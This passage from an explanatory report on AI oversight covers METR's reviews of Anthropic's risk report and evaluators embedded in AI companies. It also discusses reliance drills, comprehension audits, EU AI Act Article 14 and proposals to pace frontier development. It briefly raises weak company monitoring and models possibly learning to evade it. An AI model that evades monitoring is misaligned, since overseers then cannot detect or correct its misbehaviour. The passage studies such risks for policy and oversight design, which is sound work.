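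The review also seems to have had an effect, since METR published a second version to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was again that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic showed METR some examples that it withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

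That last detail is good evidence for working with companies, because access made METR more critical than an outsider could have been. But the public has to trust METR's account of what the examples contained. In both reviews, METR also agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic, and it largely did the same with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can tolerate an evaluator who says its evidence is poor but its model is probably safe. These cases don't show what would happen if METR said a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

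### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have since offered closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

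The company makes a real concession by giving up the power to veto a report, compared with the GPT-5.6 Sol agreement. An evaluator inside the company can also notice things that nobody thought to share. METR had said that it could not establish from ordinary pre-release tests whether models were learning to evade a company's monitoring, because this required deep access to the company's internal systems.

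Redaction can still change what readers conclude. If evaluators write that monitoring missed 30 of 100 serious incidents and the company removes the numbers as confidential, readers learn only that monitoring missed some. The agreed scope can matter more than redaction, because evaluators have no findings to redact on questions they weren't allowed to investigate. METR also now works inside two rival companies, which helps it compare them but gives it more to lose if it gets a reputation for being difficult.

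The US government is encouraging more such arrangements. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The underlying commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January, so a company could choose its auditor a month before it knows the standards. A company that chose one of the large accounting firms might be hiring an auditor that relies on that company's AI model.

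### Bank examiners and accident investigators

The main defence of these arrangements is that evaluators have no alternative. Without a legal right to access the system, an evaluator who refuses a company's terms doesn't see it, and the public learns less. METR makes a version of this argument, saying that it is useful to try out evaluations informally before anyone builds a formal system of oversight.

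Anthropic has compared METR's embedded staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both spend long periods on the premises and see confidential records, but US law entitles bank examiners to inspect a bank's affairs whether or not the bank agrees. Banks' fees fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, but a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a report.

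Bank examiners are less free than METR to publish what they find, because their reports on individual banks are normally confidential. But they have legal powers to make a bank change its behaviour, whereas METR depends on publicity. Redaction therefore matters more for METR than it would for a bank examiner.

Legal powers don't guarantee independence either. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a different federal regulator that had a reputation for being more lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year.

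Accident investigators may be a better model, because they too depend on the companies they investigate for technical knowledge. When an aircraft crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board usually invites the manufacturer's engineers to help, since nobody else knows the aircraft as well. But the board controls the investigation. It can demand records and take charge of the wreckage, and it doesn't let the manufacturer take part in deciding the cause.

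In 2024, the board was investigating why a panel had blown off a Boeing aircraft in flight. When it concluded that Boeing had given journalists unreleased information about the investigation, it cut off the company's access to information from the investigation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could pursue and which records they could see. An AI investigator with the board's powers would still need OpenAI's engineers to explain the logs and might still need its models to read them, but OpenAI could not end the investigation by withdrawing its help.

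## Measures meant to keep human judgement independent

A person investigating AI with the safety board's legal powers could still believe whatever her AI tools told her. Some proposed measures therefore target the overseer's habits, skills and tools, and others target how fast work reaches her. Researchers have tested only a few of these measures.

### Judging first

The simplest measure is to have overseers record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this pre-commitment. It protects overseers' independence by keeping the AI's verdict from anchoring theirs. It also leaves a record, so if a reviewer changes her verdict from "reject" to "approve", a colleague can ask why.

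*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. They were most helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought, who may need the help least. People also tended to trust and like systems less when they performed better with them, so an organisation that lets staff choose their own tools may end up with the ones that protect judgement worst.

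People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still switch to a wrong one, as the dermatologists did. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. Higher confidence in the first answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's. The analysis was small and exploratory, but it gives some reason to record reviewers' confidence along with their verdicts, so that a colleague could check the cases in which a confident reviewer switched to the AI's answer.

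Hiding the AI's answer also deprives people of good advice. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who answered subtasks without seeing the model's answers showed less sign of over-reliance than people who saw its two best answers. But on questions the AI had right, they scored 25 percentage points lower than people who saw those answers and, by subtraction, about 8 points lower than people with no help.

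A tool could instead hide its verdict only when its confidence is low. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI judged 60% of the statements correctly where its confidence was lowest, while people working alone judged 69.3% of those statements correctly. Deferring to the AI on them would have made the checking less accurate.

Judging a change before seeing the AI tool's answer takes time because the reviewer has to read the work herself. Suppose she handles 50 changes a day and needs four extra minutes to form her own view of each. Judging all of them first would add 200 minutes to her day, while judging a random tenth first would add only 20. The sample would show how often she disagrees with the tool when she hasn't seen its answer, though it wouldn't protect her judgement on the other 45 changes.

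### Pauses, rotation and practice without AI

A forced pause makes an overseer wait before she approves something. At 100 approvals a day, a 30-second pause before each would take 50 minutes, and she could spend that time not thinking about the decisions. Asking her a question is probably better than only making her wait. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest asking "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions that prompted reasoning helped people recognise flawed claims. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

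Rotation moves overseers between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, to protect both their attention and their ability to work unaided. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend it along with enforced breaks and shifts, but they don't say how large the effects are. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study were in effect rotating between examinations with and without AI, and their unaided detection still dropped. If the AI caused the drop, switching back and forth was not enough to prevent it.

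Regular practice without AI is the most direct way to protect the ability to work unaided. The evidence for it is indirect. Pilots lose skills they rarely practise, and people who learn with AI often learn less. None of the studies described earlier tested how much practice an auditor or code reviewer needs. If a firm of 100 reviewers spent a tenth of its hours on practice that produced no usable reviews, it would need 111 reviewers to do the same work. Practising on real work would lose less time because it produces usable reviews, and it would also show the firm what the tool misses.

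### Reliance drills

An organisation rarely knows where its AI tool's mistakes are, but it can plant some and test whether overseers catch them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly making an AI tool worse to see whether its users notice. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees.

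Hunter and colleagues call someone over-reliant if they follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone. A mistake planted to test for this must therefore be one the person could have caught. In their example, a doctor wants to test medical students who use a language model for diagnosis. GPT-4o Mini, instructed to mislead, confidently attributed a heart sound to a narrowed valve, when the actual cause was a hole between the heart's upper chambers.

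The organisation first chooses the mistake and assesses the risk. After the drill, it checks for harm. Someone who fails might get a warning the first time and a course if they fail again. If many people fail, the organisation might redesign the task or remove the AI.

Suppose an organisation plants 20 mistakes among 1,000 items. A reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes will find about 14 of them, and one who catches 30% will find about six. The organisation has to remove any uncaught planted mistakes before they do damage. It could also suppress some of the tool's correct warnings to test for omission errors.

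Drills measure independent judgement more directly than anything else an organisation could do cheaply. But they are a proposal, and the case for them rests on theory, including the finding by Yin and colleagues that paying people to find planted errors keeps them checking. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make staff anxious, or lead them to reject good advice or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that managers could misuse data from drills to judge employees' performance, and that any measure can lose its value once people aim for it. Reviewers might, for example, get better at spotting planted errors but not real ones.

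### Comprehension audits

A drill tests whether people notice mistakes, while a comprehension audit tests whether they understand the work they approved. Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for companies that automate their own AI research. An audit has as its subject a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, which may include hundreds of separate code changes. The process has six stages:

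1. Auditors with expert-level skills learn the company's systems and methods, as new employees would.
2. They follow experiments, code changes and upcoming releases, and watch for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. They choose contributions to audit, partly at random and partly because something looks risky.
4. They study each chosen contribution, give its contributors short notice, and question them for up to about 90 minutes.
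5. The contributors can ask for corrections or appeal, and the company fixes any problems.
6. Auditors report on trends and revise the grading criteria.

During the meeting, contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. For every important part of the work, at least one contributor must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves, and why they made their choices. Because contributors might have studied the work shortly before the meeting, the auditors look for evidence that they understood it when they approved it.

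In one of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional examples, a team explains the overall design well but fails on a follow-up question. In another, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline still passes because it understands what it left out. The audit therefore shows whether anyone could have objected to the work, but passing doesn't guarantee that the work is good.

| Result | Reason | Consequence |
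|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody gave adequate answers on every part examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important part, or one left by a departed expert | The company fixes the gap by a deadline and the auditors check |
| Failure | A significant gap in something important | The affected work and any release that depends on it, even for internal use, must stop until the auditors verify a fix |
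| Unable to assess | The meeting didn't happen in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |

After repeated failures, a unit loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Restrictions remain in force during an appeal, so a company can't release a product simply by appealing.

These audits protect independence of judgement and the ability to work unaided. They depend on institutional independence, because auditors who need the company's money or goodwill may be reluctant to fail anyone.

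### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can't examine everything, but they can work out how large a random sample they need. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, one random audit finds no failure with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent audits all find none with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a chance *P* of finding at least one failure, they need

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*),

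rounded up. If 25% of the work would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding a failure, then *n* = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.01, so they need 17 audits. If only 5% would fail, *n* = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.95) = 89.8, so they need 90.

Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding isolated cases. Seventeen passes in a row wouldn't rule out failures, because even if 10% of contributions would fail, the chance of that result would be 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 80%, they would need 21 audits instead of 17, and 113 instead of 90.

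Nobody had run a pilot when Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal in October 2026. They estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months and require roughly 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of company staff time, excluding the work of setting up access. It would show whether auditors agree on grades and whether they can prepare in time. If the auditors found no gaps in staff members' understanding of their work, though, the company wouldn't know whether there were none or the audits were too weak to find them.

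Auditors may use AI to explore and learn about the code, but they must run the meeting and justify the grade from their own understanding. A review board would watch for auditors who rely on AI too much. The risk is that auditors and contributors learn about the code from the same model. If both relied on its incorrect claim that a function removes duplicate data, the contributors' answer would match the auditors' notes and the contributors would pass. Auditors could reduce this risk by reading some of the code and running it themselves.

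### Second models, owned tools and published error rates

An overseer can compare AI models from different developers. This protects institutional independence, because no single supplier can stop the work by withdrawing its model. It does less to keep the overseer's judgement independent, because leading models from different companies share many errors.

An overseer could still benefit from using two such models, as the earlier figures show. Suppose two models each give yes-or-no verdicts on the same 1,000 items, each is wrong on 80, and both are wrong on 48. They disagree on 64 items. If the overseer reads those 64, she can correct 32 of the first model's 80 errors. The other 48 are among the 936 items on which the models agree, where about 5% of the verdicts are wrong. By the sampling formula, she would have to read 44 of those at random to have a 90% chance of finding even one shared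 error. A second model is therefore most useful for deciding what to read, but its agreement with the first is a poor reason to stop reading.

Overseers could also run a fixed copy of a model on their own computers, like the inspector in the earlier example. They would have to pay for hardware and specialists, but small regulators could share the cost of one installation. This protects the institution's independence but doesn't make an inspector think for herself.

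If companies published how often their checks failed, overseers would know where to look more closely. Chan and colleagues write that there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Besides the reviews of past work described earlier, they suggest that companies report some sensitive measures confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. If companies published their own figures, one that checked thoroughly and found that 5% of its changes were faulty could look worse than a rival that checked less thoroughly and found 2%.

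### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The article mentions automation bias by name, and according to Hunter and colleagues, providers must take account of people's tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

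Because the law applies to every provider selling high-risk systems in the EU, a careful provider doesn't lose customers to a careless one. But being aware of automation bias is a weak requirement. A provider might try to meet it with a warning, but warnings did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how well overseers must understand the system.

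The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not ordinary code review or financial auditing. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Slowing the work down

Most of these measures would be easier to carry out if overseers had less to check. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support the international development of tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

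Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* describes the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, a signatory quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

The letter calls for a joint effort because a company that slowed down alone could fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-company game. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework".

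In November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for a US law that would require risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. One limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company has also delayed training its next models by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

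The wait would give overseers time to study a model before it adds to their workload. At the pace Bodkin and colleagues expect, two trained auditors could complete about 17 comprehension audits in 60 days. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. In 14 days they could complete about four audits, and the chance would be 68%. But the wait wouldn't limit how much code the company's existing models write, so reviewers could still fall behind.

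### Two objections to pacing

Critics call Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. White House adviser David Sacks made this charge, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had argued in September that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

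The worry that such rules favour established companies is reasonable. An audit that costs a million dollars is a small expense for Anthropic and a large one for a new competitor, and if every company waits 60 days, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei replies that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes these passages and agrees that liability is vital but not sufficient on its own. A lawsuit is a poor remedy when a disaster causes more damage than the company can pay for.

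These replies reduce the risk of capture without removing it. The remaining risk would depend largely on who wrote the detailed rules and chose the auditors. If the companies did both, the critics would probably be right. But a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still help overseers.

Others object that the wait is too short to matter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day version, since the waits would total only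 84 days even over the six further model generations he assumes.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, with auditors verifying how they use it. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year, which they still consider too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, respond to the worry that a US slowdown would let China win by arguing that it would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

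All these forecasts depend on uncertain models of AI progress. They are also about when superintelligence arrives, which is only part of what matters for oversight. Two months to examine each new model could be valuable even if they hardly delayed superintelligence, provided the company used the time for checking and evaluators could delay the model further if they found a problem.

### Which measures can survive competition

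A company can keep up a measure on its own if the benefit to the company exceeds the cost and comes soon enough. Many inexpensive working habits meet this test, but measures that delay products or mainly benefit others do not. The following judgements are rough because few of the measures have been tried in workplaces.

| Measure | Main cost | Could one organisation keep it up alone? |
|---|---|---|
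| Judging first on a sample | Minutes a day | Yes |
| Pauses before high-stakes approvals, and rotation | Some lost time | Yes, if limited |
| Reliance drills | Planting and withdrawing errors | Yes |
| A second developer's model | Fees, and time spent on disagreements | Usually |
| Tools the overseer owns | Hardware, specialists and perhaps a weaker model | Large bodies could; others would have to share |
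| Practice without AI | Up to a tenth of working time | Only a little |
| Comprehension audits | Auditors' time and delayed releases | A pilot, but probably not binding pauses |
| Published error rates | Looking worse than silent rivals | Probably not |
| A wait before using new models | Part of a company's lead | Two weeks, but probably not 60 to 90 days |

Practice without AI is hard to sustain under competition because its benefits may take years to appear, and a rival can hire the people who received it. A firm under pressure would probably cut it first. Professional bodies could prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of unaided practice for every auditor's licence.

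A common rule helps only if someone can check that people follow it. ICML's reviewers broke a ban on AI that was hard to enforce. A rule requiring human review would be just as easy to evade, because a company could have someone approve everything without reading it. Regulators could have an outside body plant errors in each company's work and publish the share that the company's reviewers caught. Customers would then have some of the information they lack in the two-company game, and a company that let its reviewers stop checking could lose business.
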